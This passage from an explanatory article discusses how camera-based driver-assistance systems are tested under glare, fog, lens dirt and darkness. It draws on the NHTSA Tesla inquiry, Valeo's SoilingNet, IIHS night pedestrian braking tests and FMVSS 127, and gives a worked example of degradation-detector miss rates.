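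A tester could recreate a known low-sun scenario by driving west along a track towards a soft dummy car on clear evenings, with the sun at several heights. A light meter behind the windscreen records the glare. The tester then repeats the runs with a measured film of dust on the glass. Each run records the distance at which the network last tracked the dummy and the moment of the alert. The test fails if the network loses the dummy and the alert comes less than four seconds before the car would reach it. The tester can measure the delay at lower, safer speeds and convert it into metres at 70 mph.

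Glare, fog and dust were known hazards. NHTSA calls them "relatively common", and Tesla built a detector for such conditions in 2021. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla to list the conditions the system cannot recognise, which is in effect a request for Tesla's list of known hazardous scenarios.

To show with 95% confidence that unknown scenarios cause fewer than one crash in 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles without such a crash (10 million × ln 20). Tesla's cars cover that distance quickly, but the calculation assumes that somebody would recognise a crash caused by an unknown scenario. If Tesla can't identify every crash with FSD engaged from its logs, the miles with missed crashes are counted as crash-free.

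### Mud and water on the lens

NHTSA's case is mostly about light and particles in the air. In its July letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and mentions wipers as a way to clear rain. Dirt on a lens is a minor part of the case, though NHTSA also asks in the letter about a December 2024 update that improved the cleaning of blocked cameras.

Dirt is a bigger problem for a car's external parking cameras, because they sit close to the road and have no windscreen in front of them. SoilingNet, from researchers at the car-parts supplier Valeo, is a neural network trained to recognise dirt on these cameras. It labels opaque dirt, such as mud, separately from transparent dirt, such as water drops, because mud blocks the view while a drop distorts it but leaves some of it usable. The researchers also showed that the dirt detector can share most of its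 network with an object detector, which saves computing time in the car.

Part of the data appeared in WoodScape, a public dataset from four wide-angle cameras around the car. It has detailed labels on more than 10,000 images and covers nine tasks, including dirt detection.

A later design, TiledSoilingNet, divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each tile every type of dirt covers. The car can then aim a cleaning jet at the dirty areas and keep using the clean parts of the image. The location of the dirt matters more than the total amount, because mud over 10% of the picture may be harmless if it covers the sky but could hide a child behind the bumper if it is elsewhere.

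Images of dirty lenses are slow to collect, so the Valeo team also trained a program to generate artificial dirt and its outline. Adding these images to the training data raised dirt-detection accuracy by 18%. As with artificial shadows on pavements, this gain is meaningful only if the test images show real dirt.

Test results can mislead even when the dirt is real. *Soiling Detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* reports imprecise labels in WoodScape's dirt images and leakage between the training and test data. Neighbouring video frames show the same splash of mud, so testers should keep them together in either the training set or the test set and count splashes instead of frames, as they should with photographs of the same crack.

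All these detectors check for dirt on the lens, but none of the scores measures how much dirt it takes before the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

### Braking for pedestrians at night

Physical braking tests measure whether the car stops. In a study published in January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, drove three cars at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing a dark road. The dummy wore black or white clothes, reflective strips or a reflective jacket, and the researchers varied the street lighting. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one.

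Reflective strips make a person easier for human drivers to see, but the Honda and the Mazda did particularly badly with them, possibly because the strips appear as separate bright lines and break up the outline of the body. The Forester used a stereo camera, which, like those that guard machines, can detect an obstacle without recognising a person. The Forester's result shows that cameras alone can cope with these scenes, so a poor result at night is not in itself an argument for radar.

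Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, will make such tests compulsory in the US. It requires new cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians, avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph, and detect pedestrians both in daylight and in the dark. The rule as issued takes effect in September 2029. An association of carmakers challenged it in court in January 2025, but Jalopnik still gave 2029 as the starting date when it reported on the upgraded Tesla investigation.

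The standard's track tests would reveal little about the Tesla crashes. They exclude driving towards a low sun, and testers may not run them when fog, smoke or other particles reduce visibility. This makes the results repeatable, but a car can pass them all and still be unable to see in the three conditions NHTSA is investigating. The standard does require the car to detect when an obstructed sensor degrades its braking system and to tell the driver. That requirement would be much easier to enforce if the standard specified a fixed amount of dirt and a time limit for the warning.

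### When a clear image defeats the model

In an image of a dark road, a reflective strip on a person's clothing is sharp and well exposed. A degradation detector that measures image quality would not flag the image, yet the braking system may fail to detect the person. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can validate a degradation detector without the model it protects.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 scenes, the image is degraded in 200. The detector flags 190 of these and none of the clear ones, so its miss rate judged on image quality is 5%. The driving model fails in 100 scenes, 60 with degraded images and 40 with clear ones.

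| | Driving model fails | Detector flags the failure | Failures without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Clear images | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 57 | 43 |

Judged on the failures that matter to the driver, the same detector misses 43%.

An update to the driving model changes the detector's miss rate even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a new version fails in only 20 of the degraded scenes and still in 40 of the clear ones. The detector now flags 19 of 60 failures, so its miss rate rises to 68%. But the car is slightly safer, because failures without a warning fall from 43 to 41. The number of failures per mile that come without a warning is therefore a better measure than the miss rate alone, and Tesla would have to measure it again for version 15.

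Separate validation is still useful for the physical part of the problem. A tester can measure visibility in fog, light at the windscreen or the share of a lens covered by mud, and check that the detector responds to each within a second. If the detector can't recognise a covered lens, the tester doesn't need to try anything else. The results remain valid when the driving model changes, as long as the camera and detector stay the same.

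The severity at which the detector should respond depends on the driving model. If one version of the model starts missing pedestrians when visibility drops to 150 metres and the next at 80, a threshold that suits the second would be dangerous for the first. Developers therefore have to run the detector and the driving model on the same scenes, find where the model begins to fail, and set the detector to respond well before that point.

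When a model fails on a clear image, detecting the failure requires another source of evidence. The model's own confidence is the easiest to obtain, but it can be high when the model is wrong, as it was when the bridge inspection model mistook graffiti for a crack. A second sensor is better because it doesn't share the camera's weaknesses. If radar on a test car detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera system detects none, one of them is wrong, however clear the image is. A manufacturer could use radar this way to collect failures during testing even if it sells cars without it. Radar has blind spots too, and may detect the person in reflective strips only faintly, so testers still have to put a dummy on a dark road and check whether the car stops.
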